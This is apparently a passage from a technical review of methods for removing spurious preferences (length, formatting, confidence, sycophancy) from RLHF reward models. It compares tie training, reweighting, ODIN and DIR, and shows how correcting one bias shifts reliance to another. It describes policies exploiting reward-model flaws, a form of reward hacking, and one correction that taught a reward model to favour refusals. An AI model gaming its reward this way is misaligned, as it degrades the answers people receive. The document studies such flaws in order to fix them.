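Correcting a reward model's scores after training leaves what the model has learned unchanged. A developer who can retrain the model can also change the training comparisons so that a spurious feature no longer predicts which response is preferred, or add a term to the loss that penalises reliance on that feature.

### Answers borrowed from other prompts

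In ordinary preference data, both answers address the prompt, so a reward model can do well without making much use of the prompt. If 80% of chosen answers are the longer ones, always choosing the longer answer gives 80% accuracy. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding answers written for other prompts to the training data.

Their method takes a prompt with its two answers and adds four answers from two other randomly chosen prompts. The six answers form fifteen pairs. The original pair keeps its recorded winner. Eight pairs combine an answer to the original prompt with an answer to another prompt, and the answer to the original prompt wins. The remaining six pairs contain only answers to other prompts and are labeled ties. For a prompt about autumn leaves, a short answer about leaves therefore beats a long, bulleted answer about mortgages, and the mortgage answer ties with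 a two-line answer about chess.

The winning and losing answers in the eight mixed pairs come from the same pool, so on average they don't differ in length, layout or any other property that doesn't depend on the prompt. Across all fifteen pairs, the average length difference between winner and loser falls to a fifteenth of what it was. The method doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features.

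The method assumes that a rejected answer is still an acceptable reply to its own prompt, because the new labels rank it above every off-topic answer. It also assumes that people's choices depend only on how well an answer serves the prompt and on "artifacts" unrelated to the prompt. This division misclassifies some features. Agreement with the user depends on what the user said, so the method does not correct sycophancy. A false claim is usually false whatever the prompt, so the method trains the reward model to give no preference to a true answer over a false one when both are off-topic.

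Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the extra pairs remove any effect of artifacts on the label. But the original pairs remain in the data, and length still predicts the winner in them. A flexible network could learn to pick the on-topic answer and, if both are on-topic, the longer one. That rule fits the new pairs perfectly, so the method relies on the network not learning this kind of two-step rule.

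The method raised the RewardBench score of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it, which reads both answers and predicts the winner, from 80.6% to 84.2%. For policies trained with DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%. These figures measure general quality and don't show which features the reward model stopped using.

### Rewriting answers to change one feature

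Counterfactual augmentation is more targeted. The developer picks a feature, has a language model rewrite answers to add it, and trains the reward model to prefer the version without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on such pairs for the biases they had measured. The average skew difference, which compares how often the model and people favour the version with the feature, fell from 20.5% to 10.0%. Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with the human majority, fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

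Miscalibration is a harder test than skew difference. People chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs. A model that chose it at random at the same rate would have a skew difference of zero but would disagree with people on about 45% of pairs. The repair brought the models' overall rates closer to people's but did less to teach them when people prefer an answer with the feature. The labels may be part of the reason, since they always mark the version with the feature as worse. That suits padding better than it suits lists, which raters often liked.

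Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, apply the idea to length alone and first identify the pairs that need correcting. They rewrite each answer at several lengths while keeping its meaning, and flag a pair if the reward model changes its choice in more than half of the comparisons. If the model favoured a long answer A over a short answer B in a flagged pair, they add a pair in which B beats a version of A cut to B's length. They also add pairs in which A beats an equally long version of itself with worse content, such as one with details missing.

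Their labels rest on the assumption that any preference between two answers of similar length reflects content, which may not be true. For example, the shortened A might lose to B because B has bullet points, and training on that label would strengthen a formatting bias.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues propose tie training as the remedy for the spurious weights they derive. It adds training pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and picks the winner of each pair at random. This doesn't teach the model that a feature is bad, and the loss function stays the same.

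The random labels make the mean feature difference zero, so ties do not push any weight up or down at the start of training. Their effect comes from the second-moment matrix Σ. In a perfect tie, the quality difference is zero, so the tie matrix has entries only for the spurious features. If a share α of the training pairs are ordinary and the rest are ties, the weights solve

[αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie] θ = (2α/β) μ

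A larger entry in the matrix increases the penalty on a weight. If the model gives length a large weight, it confidently predicts winners in the ties, and half of those predictions are wrong. The curvature of the loss therefore increases in the spurious directions and stays the same in the direction of quality.

In the earlier example with biased raters, the weights were 0.20 for quality, 0.08 for length and 0.02 for formatting. Adding one tie per ordinary pair, with length and formatting varying independently in the ties and each having a mean squared difference of 1, reduces the weight on length to 0.038. The weight on formatting barely changes, to 0.019, and the weight on quality rises slightly to 0.21. With nine ties per ordinary pair, the weight on length falls to 0.008. For the raters who judged only quality, the spurious weights were already zero, and adding ties doesn't change them.

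Moya and colleagues tested ties on the hotel task, using pairs of hotels with nearly equal quality scores but very different irrelevant details, such as building age and lobby size.

| Test pairs | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Correlations removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Correlations reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

In their small neural network, where more ordinary data had not helped, ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%.

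These gains are large and come with no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a formula determined which hotels were equally good. For real answers, recognising a tie takes the same judgement of quality that the reward model is supposed to learn. Moya and colleagues reply that near-ties also work. They suggest rewriting answers to vary suspected features or, if no feature is suspected, pairing answers across prompts much as RRM does. They leave constructing ties automatically as an open problem.

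Asking raters to identify ties doesn't correct a bias that the raters themselves have. If they give length 0.4 times the weight of quality, they will call two answers tied when one is one unit longer and the other is 0.4 units better. A reward model with the same bias already gives those answers equal scores, so training on them with random labels does not change its weights on average.

Correcting a style bias is easier when there is a reference answer. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, teach a language model new facts by pairing a correct answer with the model's own attempt. About two thirds of the attempts were factually right, so ordinary DPO would mostly penalize the model's style. They have another model check each attempt against the reference or the source document. If the attempt is right, they reverse the label so that the attempt is preferred, and weight the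 pair so that the style differences cancel. For example, if two pairs differ in fact and three only in style, each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the style differences sum to 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0.

In experiments, this method raised accuracy where ordinary DPO did not. The cancellation depends on the style gap being about the same in every pair, and it is exact only at the start of training. The method also relies on factual questions having a right answer to check against, which requests for advice usually lack.

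### Choosing which ties to use

*Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026, starts from a pool of ties and asks which ones are worth training on. The researchers make the pool by changing the spurious features of chosen answers, so each tie contains an answer and its altered copy. Averaged over both possible labels, the push that a tie gives the model is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d

where d is the difference in spurious features and m is the gap between the implicit rewards that the current model gives the two answers. If the gap is zero, so is the push.

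One selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce spurious reliance, which requires gradients and the curvature of the loss. Another rule needs less computation and takes the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. The researchers prove that no other rule based on gaps alone does better on average, to first order, assuming the pool's spurious differences follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as the training data's.

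They tested both rules on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one task, the model again compared hotels. In the other, it had to prefer the safe answer in each pair, and the safe answers usually contained more emojis in training but fewer at test time. With 500 ties, the rule that needs less compute reached 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, while randomly chosen ties reached 74.6% and 59.3%. Random selection needed more than 750 ties to match that rule's results with 300 ties on hotels and 500 on emojis. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool. The rule that needs more compute did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis.

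In both tasks, the researchers could change the spurious features without changing anything else. A rewriting model would make some mistakes, so a large score gap might mean that the rewrite had made the answer worse. A rule that selects pairs with large gaps would pick exactly those pairs, wrongly treating them as ties, and giving them random labels would teach the reward model to ignore a real difference in quality.

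### Reweighting the pairs already in the data

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, adds no new pairs. The researchers train a reward model as usual, then sample many slightly different versions of it that still fit the data. For each training pair, they measure whether versions with a lower loss on that pair also have a lower loss on each part of RM-Bench. The resulting number, the pair's susceptibility, estimates how the benchmark results would change if the pair counted for more. They then set a target, for example a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Hard ones, and compute

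weight of pair j = 1 + α · (χ⁺t)_j

Here t is the target, χ is the table of susceptibilities, α is the strength of the change, and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest reweighting that would produce the target if responses were linear. If a weight is negative, the method swaps the chosen and rejected answers. It then trains a new model on the reweighted data.

The experiment used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward. One target applied to each difficulty level as a whole, and another had separate goals for five domains. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly.

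| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Target by difficulty | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Target by difficulty and domain | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the simpler target, the model gained 14.2 points on Hard pairs and lost 14.0 on Easy ones, so it relied less on style but was no better overall at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. The detailed target improved the overall score but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, possibly because it fitted the weights to peculiarities of RM-Bench. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is an independent test.

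The simpler target's worst side effect was lower accuracy on harmless requests that a chatbot should not refuse. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy pairs and from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal pairs, even though both answers in a Normal pair have the same style.

The researchers traced most of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them, which trained the model to prefer those refusals. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained the model, the Easy loss shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard pairs remained. The attempt to reduce reliance on length had made the reward model favour refusing. The researchers could find the cause only because each weight belongs to a pair they could read.

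The weights also worked for other sizes of the same model family, raising Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B, but they raised it by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished reward model, has raised accuracy on Hard pairs by up to 13.2 points with no retraining.

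### Separate scores for length and quality

Other corrections change the loss instead of the data. ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two output layers, one for a length score and one for a quality score. The model is trained to predict people's choices from the two scores combined. An extra term in the loss rewards correlation between the length score and the answer's length, and penalises correlation between the quality score and length. The developer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

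This treats all length as spurious. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right treatment depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. They keep both scores and add a third output that reads only the prompt:

score = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length score(x, y)

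The model learns w(x) from the preference data, so the credit for length can vary by prompt. With this addition, scoring an answer takes 0.75% longer.

Bu and colleagues compared this with ODIN and with training data balanced by length, using Vicuna-7B and the WebGPT comparisons. They labeled test pairs "length-neutral" or "length-sensitive" based on the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

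| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive | Policy's average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN fixed many errors in one group but caused at least as many in the other, a pattern consistent with overcorrection. The adaptive model did better on both counts than either extreme would suggest. With GPT-4o as the judge, its policy won 37% of comparisons against the uncorrected model's policy and lost 28%, while ODIN's policy won 28% and lost 31%.

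It is unclear whether the adaptive model restored only useful length. The uncorrected model's 64.2% error rate suggests that raters preferred the shorter answer in most of the "length-neutral" pairs, so the split reflects the raters' choices and not an independent judgement of what each question needed. The adaptive model still makes more errors in that group. Since w(x) comes from the same choices, it will also restore credit for padding wherever raters liked padding.

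### Penalising information about a feature

ODIN penalises correlation, which only captures straight-line relationships. A reward model that favoured medium-length answers over short and long ones could depend on length even if its scores had no correlation with it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present DIR, a method that instead penalises mutual information, which measures statistical dependence of any form.

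DIR trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier takes the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers and predicts a feature such as whether the chosen answer is longer. The penalty is large if the classifier gives the true label a higher probability than labels from other pairs in the batch. Training alternates between the classifier, which learns to detect the feature, and the reward model, which learns to predict preferences without letting the classifier detect it.

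DIR can target any labeled feature, not only length. In a test of format bias, an ordinary reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, and DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Li and colleagues tested sycophancy with a fixed phrase, a much simpler target than real flattery. They inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the training pairs, usually in the chosen answer. When the phrase appeared in the worse answer of each test pair, the ordinary model preferred the better answer 82.6% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the model trained with DIR.

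The effect on length was smaller. The correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell from 0.53 to 0.47, although this figure mixes different prompts and so is a poor measure of how much the reward model relies on length. A policy trained with PPO on DIR's scores wrote shorter answers than the starting model (679 tokens against 754), and its average over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2. About three quarters of that rise came from TriviaQA, where most of the other reward models also produced large gains.

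Li and colleagues also penalised length and sycophancy together, with a separate classifier for each. The joint model improved on the ordinary one in both respects, but each correction was less effective than when used alone. On the sycophancy test, accuracy was 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with both, so the joint model kept less than a third of the gain. When the phrase appeared in 80% of training pairs, the joint model kept most of the gain (85.1% against 86.2%). Correlation with length was also slightly higher with both penalties than with the length penalty alone. The published tables don't show whether one correction strengthened the other bias, because they give no sycophancy result for the model corrected only for length and no length result for the model corrected only for sycophancy.

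### Features nobody named

The methods differ in how much the designer has to know beforehand, and therefore in what they do about a bias that nobody suspected.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Effect on an unnamed feature |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Only the existing dataset | Reduces it if it doesn't depend on the prompt |
| Counterfactual augmentation | A named feature and a way to rewrite it | None by design |
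| Tie training, with or without selection | Pairs of equally good answers | Reduces it if it varies within the ties |
| Susceptibility reweighting | A benchmark that exposes the bias | Unconstrained unless the benchmark measures it |
| ODIN and adaptive correction | Length | None by design |
| DIR | A label for each feature | None by design |

A feature's weight can still change under "none by design". In the example with biased raters, if the developer knows about length but not formatting, the ties differ only in length. With one tie per ordinary pair, the weight on length then falls from 0.08 to 0.033, but the weight on formatting rises from 0.02 to 0.041. Longer answers in that example also tend to have more formatting, so when the ties penalize the weight on length, formatting partly replaces length as a predictor of the raters' choices. Ties that varied both features had left the weight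 on formatting almost unchanged.

Varying everything at once, as RRM does, avoids the need to guess which biases to correct. It is also less efficient, because the effect of a tie depends on how much its two answers differ in the features the model relies on, and random off-topic answers may differ little in those. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a strong correction of listed biases and a weaker one that also reaches some unlisted biases.

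## How correcting one bias shifts reliance to another

Correcting for length can increase the influence of formatting or confidence in two ways. If the developer retrains the reward model without length, the weights on the other features change because the model now uses them to fit choices that length used to explain. If the developer instead subtracts the length term from a finished model's score, the other weights stay the same, but the policy can still shift along other features because rewarding length had also been changing the features correlated with it.

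### Retraining without length

In the three-feature example with biased raters, the fitted reward model gives quality a weight of 0.20, length 0.08 and formatting 0.02. Suppose the developer forces the length weight to zero and refits the other two on the same comparisons. Write θ_1 for the old weight on length and θ_r for the old weights on the remaining features. Σ_rr contains the second moments of the remaining features with one another, and Σ_r1 contains their second moments with length. In the model of Moya and colleagues, with β = 1 as for an ordinary reward model, the original weights satisfy

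Σ_rr θ_r + Σ_r1 θ_1 = 2μ_r

Without length, the new weights θ_r′ satisfy

Σ_rr θ_r′ = 2μ_r

The comparisons have not changed, so the right-hand sides are equal. Equating the left-hand sides and solving gives

θ_r′ = θ_r + Σ_rr⁻¹ Σ_r1 θ_1

The factor Σ_rr⁻¹Σ_r1 contains the coefficients from a regression of length on the other features. In this example, the best linear prediction of the length difference in a pair is 0.21 times the quality difference plus 0.46 times the formatting difference. Refitting therefore adds 0.08 × 0.21 ≈ 0.017 to the weight on quality and 0.08 × 0.46 ≈ 0.037 to the weight on formatting.

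| Feature | Original weight | Length subtracted, no refit | Refitted without length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.217 |
| Length | 0.080 | 0 | 0 |
| Formatting | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.057 |

Refitting without length raises the weight on formatting from 10% to 26% of the weight on quality. This is omitted-variable bias, which arises here because raters still prefer long answers and formatting predicts well which answer is longer. Adding pairs that differ only in length and are labeled as ties moves the weights toward these refitted values.

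Correcting for length leaves the other weights unchanged if the model gave length no weight to begin with, as happens when raters judge only quality and the model can observe it fully. The same is true if length has a zero second moment with every other feature. A single feature can keep its weight while others change. In this example, formatting would keep its weight of 0.02 if it carried no information about length beyond what quality already provides. Its second moment with length would then be 0.06 instead of 0.5. If it were below 0.06, refitting would lower the weight on formatting.

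Correcting one bias can shift reliance to another even when the raters are unbiased. When raters judged only quality but the model's measure of quality was noisy, length gained a weight of 0.028 as a substitute for quality. Dropping length from that model raised the weight on formatting from 0.007 to 0.020.

### The precedent in image classification

Researchers had already observed a similar problem in image classifiers. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a network has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has an urban or country background and an urban or country object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other.

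An ordinary network was right 97.6% of the time on pictures with the same mix of matches. Li and colleagues then labelled one of the two cues in the training data and tested methods that reduce reliance on a labelled cue. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of pictures the network handles worst, and subsampling discards pictures until the groups are equal in size. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues don't match the car.

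| Training method | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Subsampling, background labelled | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling, object labelled | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

Each method reduced the loss from the labelled cue but increased the loss from the unlabelled one. Two other methods did the same, and across all four, the loss from the unlabelled cue was 1.2 to 3.9 times that of an ordinary network. With labels for both cues, group DRO reduced both losses, to 10.9 and 3.6 points.

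Some methods need no labels because they infer the shortcut from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. Their results depended on when that training stopped. After one pass through the data, the network mostly predicted the background, and after two passes its predictions depended on the background and the object about equally. With the one-pass network, one such method, JTT, reduced the background loss to 8.1 points, but the object loss rose to 13.3. With the two-pass network, the object loss fell to 5.3 points and the background loss rose to 23.3.

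The effect was weaker on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and networks learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. Repainting training pictures in random artistic styles made a network rely less on texture, but adding a watermark to carton pictures then raised its accuracy on them by 36 points, compared with 30 without the repainting. That difference is only three pictures, because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per category. Li and colleagues think the repainting left the watermark visible or even made it stand out more, which would make the increase a side effect of that particular edit.

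### More errors without more weight

Li and colleagues interpret the larger accuracy losses as increased reliance on the other cue. Accuracy alone cannot establish increased reliance, because a cue can cause more mistakes even when the network's weight on it has not changed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves this for a simplified classifier whose cues are independent once the correct class is known.

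In that classifier, a cue that matches the class 95% of the time adds log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to the evidence for the correct class when it matches and subtracts 2.94 when it does not. Suppose the car itself adds 2.0. If the background matches and the object does not, the two cues cancel, and the classifier is right with a total of 2.0 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.0. Without the background, the object has the same weight but nothing cancels it, so the total is 2.0 − 2.94 = −0.94 and the classifier is wrong.

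If both cues mismatch, removing the background improves the total from −3.89 to −0.94. Alavi proves that accuracy on the worst-performing group never falls as a correction covers more cues, though accuracy on other groups can. This fits the UrbanCars figures, where pictures with both cues mismatched lost less accuracy under every partly labelled method than under ordinary training. In simulations of the simplified classifier, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of 19,200 changes in accuracy. When the correction edited only half the training examples, the corrected cue kept some weight and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

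A reward model's weights are more likely to change than this classifier's. Longer answers usually have more formatting whether they win or lose, so length and formatting are not independent given the winner. If they were, their second moment in the three-feature example would be about 0.004, the product of their mean differences, but it is 0.5.

Alavi also analyses corrections that rewrite training examples, and finds that faulty rewrites can make a remaining cue more influential by reducing the weight on the real evidence. Suppose the real evidence is right 99% of the time and one uncorrected cue matches the label 95% of the time. If more than about 4% of the accepted rewrites reverse the real evidence but keep the old label, the model can follow the cue when the two conflict. With no uncorrected cue, the limit is 50%. Counterfactual augmentation of preference data carries a similar risk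 if the rewriting model changes an answer's quality along with its length.

### Subtracting length from a finished score

A developer who subtracts length from the score leaves every other weight alone. Lamparth and colleagues calculate what happens to the policy when the score is a weighted sum of features and the reference policy's features have a Gaussian distribution. Let C be the correlation matrix of those features, each scaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let w contain the weights in the score. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(reward/β), which gives a density proportional to

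exp(−½ φᵀC⁻¹φ) · exp(w·φ/β)

Completing the square turns this into another Gaussian. Its spread and correlations are the same as before, and its mean is

mean features = Cw/β

Each term in the score therefore moves every feature correlated with it. For example, let the score be 1 × length + 0.5 × confidence + 1 × quality, let the true reward be quality alone, and set β = 0.5. In the reference policy, length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality and −0.5 with confidence, perhaps because longer answers have more room for caveats. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The first three rows of the table show how far each term moves the policy's average length, confidence and quality.

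| | Length | Confidence | Quality (true reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the length term | +2.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Effect of the confidence term | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Effect of the quality term | +0.6 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Policy with all three terms | 2.1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Policy without the length term | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

With the original score, the trained policy's responses are no more confident on average than the reference policy's, even though the reward model gives confident responses higher scores. The length term lowers confidence by exactly as much as the confidence term raises it, so a developer who tested only the trained policy would find no sign of a confidence bias. Removing the length term raises average confidence by one standard deviation.

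True reward falls from 2.6 to 2.0 because rewarding length had also raised quality by 0.6. Length does not directly improve an answer in this example, but the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better. The rise in confidence does not directly affect true reward, which does not depend on confidence. If length and confidence had been uncorrelated, true reward would have fallen by the same 0.6 with no change in confidence.

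#### What refitting would have done

Retraining without length would have produced a different policy. If the training comparisons have the same correlations as the reference policy's answers, then under the refitting formula the weight on confidence falls from 0.5 to 0 and the weight on quality rises from 1 to 1.3. The policy then has an average confidence of 0 and a true reward of 2.6, the same as before the correction, while average length falls from 2.1 to 0.78.

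This holds for any weights in the model. Refitting sets Σ_rr θ_r′ equal to the old Σ_rr θ_r + Σ_r1 θ_1, and when the correlations match, these sums determine the policy's averages on the remaining features. In the earlier example, the weight on formatting nearly tripled, from 0.020 to 0.057, but the policy would use no more formatting than before, because the larger direct reward for formatting exactly offsets the loss of the formatting that used to come with length.

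The balance fails if the features are correlated differently in the reward model's training data than in the reference policy's answers. For example, if length, formatting and quality were uncorrelated in the policy's answers, average formatting would nearly triple along with its weight. Such differences are likely in practice because developers often train reward models on answers from many other chatbots. A larger weight on a feature that the correction didn't target is therefore a reason to test the policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy has changed.

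DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so the distinction between subtracting and retraining is less clear. R-DPO, a variant Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a length penalty to the training loss. Lamparth and colleagues point out that R-DPO's ideal result is the same as subtracting a fixed penalty from ordinary DPO's implicit reward, but training on a limited set of comparisons may not achieve it. They recommend comparing the policies' behaviour before and after the correction for such methods.

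### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policies for the original and corrected scores at the same β. They check whether true reward changes and whether the average of any untargeted spurious feature changes. In the Gaussian example, changing the reference policy's correlations can produce every outcome with the same reward model and correction. The table uses the same weights and β as before, and confidence and quality remain uncorrelated.

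| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Success with a side shift | −0.5 | −0.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Substitution, harmful | −0.5 | 0.3 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Substitution, neutral | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

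Even in the last row, the policy's answers get shorter, but confidence and quality stay the same. In such cases, Lamparth and colleagues suggest reporting the KL divergence between the two policies to show whether the correction had a harmless effect or none at all.

Testing partial corrections shows whether a smaller correction would fix an overcorrection. In the overcorrection row, subtracting half of the correction term lowers true reward by 0.3, and no fraction improves on the original score.

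Measured changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change in a feature only if it exceeds the measurement noise. Tracking more features raises the chance that at least one change exceeds the noise by accident. The researchers accept these false positives because they would rather not miss a real substitution. Averages can also hide a change, for example if a policy becomes more confident on half the prompts and less confident on the other half.

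Their definition of a side shift includes changes in either direction. In one of their simulations, the targeted feature and the other spurious feature have a correlation of +0.5. By their formulas, the correction lowers the policy's average on the other feature from about 0.43 to 0.28, closer to the reference policy's average of zero. True reward also falls, so they classify the result as harmful substitution, even though the policy now exploits both spurious features less. A developer would probably call this overcorrection. Claims of substitution are more informative when they state which way the other feature moved.

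#### Comparing policies at the same distance

The result can also depend on what the developer holds fixed. Removing the length term narrows the spread of scores, and smaller gaps between scores move the policy less at the same β. In the main example, the KL divergence from the reference policy falls from 4.7 to 2.5. At β = 0.5, even a perfect reward model, which scored quality alone, would give a true reward of 2.0, less than the 2.6 from the biased score.

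Stretching the corrected scores to their original spread restores the divergence to 4.7. The next table compares true reward at the same β and at the same divergence. It also includes a version of the example in which confidence has a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 in the reward model, and the original divergence is 5.2.

| Weight on confidence | Original score | Length removed, same β | Length removed, same divergence |
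|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.28 |

At equal divergence from the reference policy, the correction improves true reward with the smaller weight on confidence but remains harmful with the larger one. With the smaller weight, average confidence still rises from 0 to 1.37, so the outcome changes from harmful substitution to success with a side shift. With the larger weight, the correction remains harmful because the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference policy, and without the length term to oppose it, the confidence term accounts for more of that distance. In this model, the correction is harmful at equal divergence when the weight on confidence exceeds about 0.63.

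Lamparth and colleagues warn that rescaling rewards can change how a correction is classified, and they define a rescaled version of the correction to separate the effect of rescaling from that of the correction itself. This matters because many reinforcement-learning programs rescale rewards during training.

### How the audit data affects the correction

To decide how much to subtract, a developer estimates how much the reward model relies on length, using a fixed set of prompts and answers called audit data. If the score is a weighted sum of the measured features, any sufficiently varied audit data gives the same estimate. Otherwise, the estimate depends on which answers the developer audits.

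Lamparth and colleagues demonstrate this with a score that includes the term x + x², where x is the answer's length in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The slope of this term is 1 at the average length and −2 for answers 1.5 standard deviations shorter, so the same reward model can reward or penalise extra length depending on the set of answers. The score also includes quality and another spurious feature, each with a weight of 1. Length has a correlation of 0.2 with quality and 0.3 with the other feature, and β is 4. Before any correction, the policy's average length is 0.75 standard deviations above the reference policy's.

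| Audit answers | Estimated reliance on length | Policy's average length after correction | Change in other feature | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average length as the reference policy's | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 | Harmful substitution |
| 1.5 standard deviations shorter | −1.40 | 1.45 | +0.21 | +0.14 | Success with a side shift |

Both rows use the same reward model, reference policy and correction method. With the short audit answers, the estimate is negative, so the correction adds a bonus for length. The policy's average length nearly doubles, and quality rises with it. This still meets the definition of success, which requires less reliance on length only in the audit data. Lamparth and colleagues simulated each case 50 times with 100,000 comparisons, and the outcome matched the prediction every time. The switch occurs when the audit answers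 average about 0.35 standard deviations shorter than the reference policy's.

A similar dependence may explain why the length correction built from maths solutions backfired for AllenAI's reward model on RewardBench 2.

The estimate can also pick up differences between prompts. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to every answer to an essay prompt. The extra point has no effect on the policy, but because essays are long, a regression that pools all prompts would attribute part of it to length and subtract too much. Two reward models that would train identical policies can therefore receive different corrections. Lamparth and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average features before estimating the reliance.

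### How substitution differs from over-optimisation

Over-optimisation can also lower true reward while the reward model's score rises, but it does so without any change to the reward model. As β falls or best-of-N draws more answers, true reward may rise at first and then fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Lamparth and colleagues use "substitution" only for harm caused by editing the reward, which can occur even when optimisation is moderate.

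The main Gaussian example has no over-optimisation. True reward is 1.3/β with the original score and 1/β with the corrected one, so both keep rising as β falls, and stopping earlier never gives a better policy. Real answers, unlike those in the model, cannot improve without limit. Doubling β from 0.5 to 1 halves the rise in confidence, from 1.0 to 0.5, and the loss of true reward, from 0.6 to 0.3. At both values, the loss is 23% of the true reward under the original score.

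A developer can tell the two problems apart by training policies on the original and corrected scores at several values of β and plotting true reward against KL divergence for each score. If a curve rises and then falls, the policy is over-optimising that score, and stopping earlier would help. If the corrected score's curve lies below the original's at the same divergence, the correction has made the reward worse, and the averages of the other spurious features then help to distinguish substitution from overcorrection. Both problems can occur together, since a corrected score that leaves confidence uncorrected may also reach its peak true reward sooner.

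## Experiments in which one bias replaced another

In the Gaussian example, removing the reward for length raises a policy's confidence and lowers its true reward. Lamparth and colleagues found the same two effects in a real language model. They trained it with and without a length penalty, and the versions with the larger penalty wrote shorter answers, stated slightly more confidence and got many more trivia questions wrong. Of the published results on reward corrections, this is the closest to a direct demonstration of bias substitution, but why accuracy fell is still uncertain.

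### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that draws several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with four answers per prompt and β = 0.02.

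The reward was the reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds. Invented details raise this reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, and at λ = 8 the penalty for about 32 extra tokens would cancel that gain.

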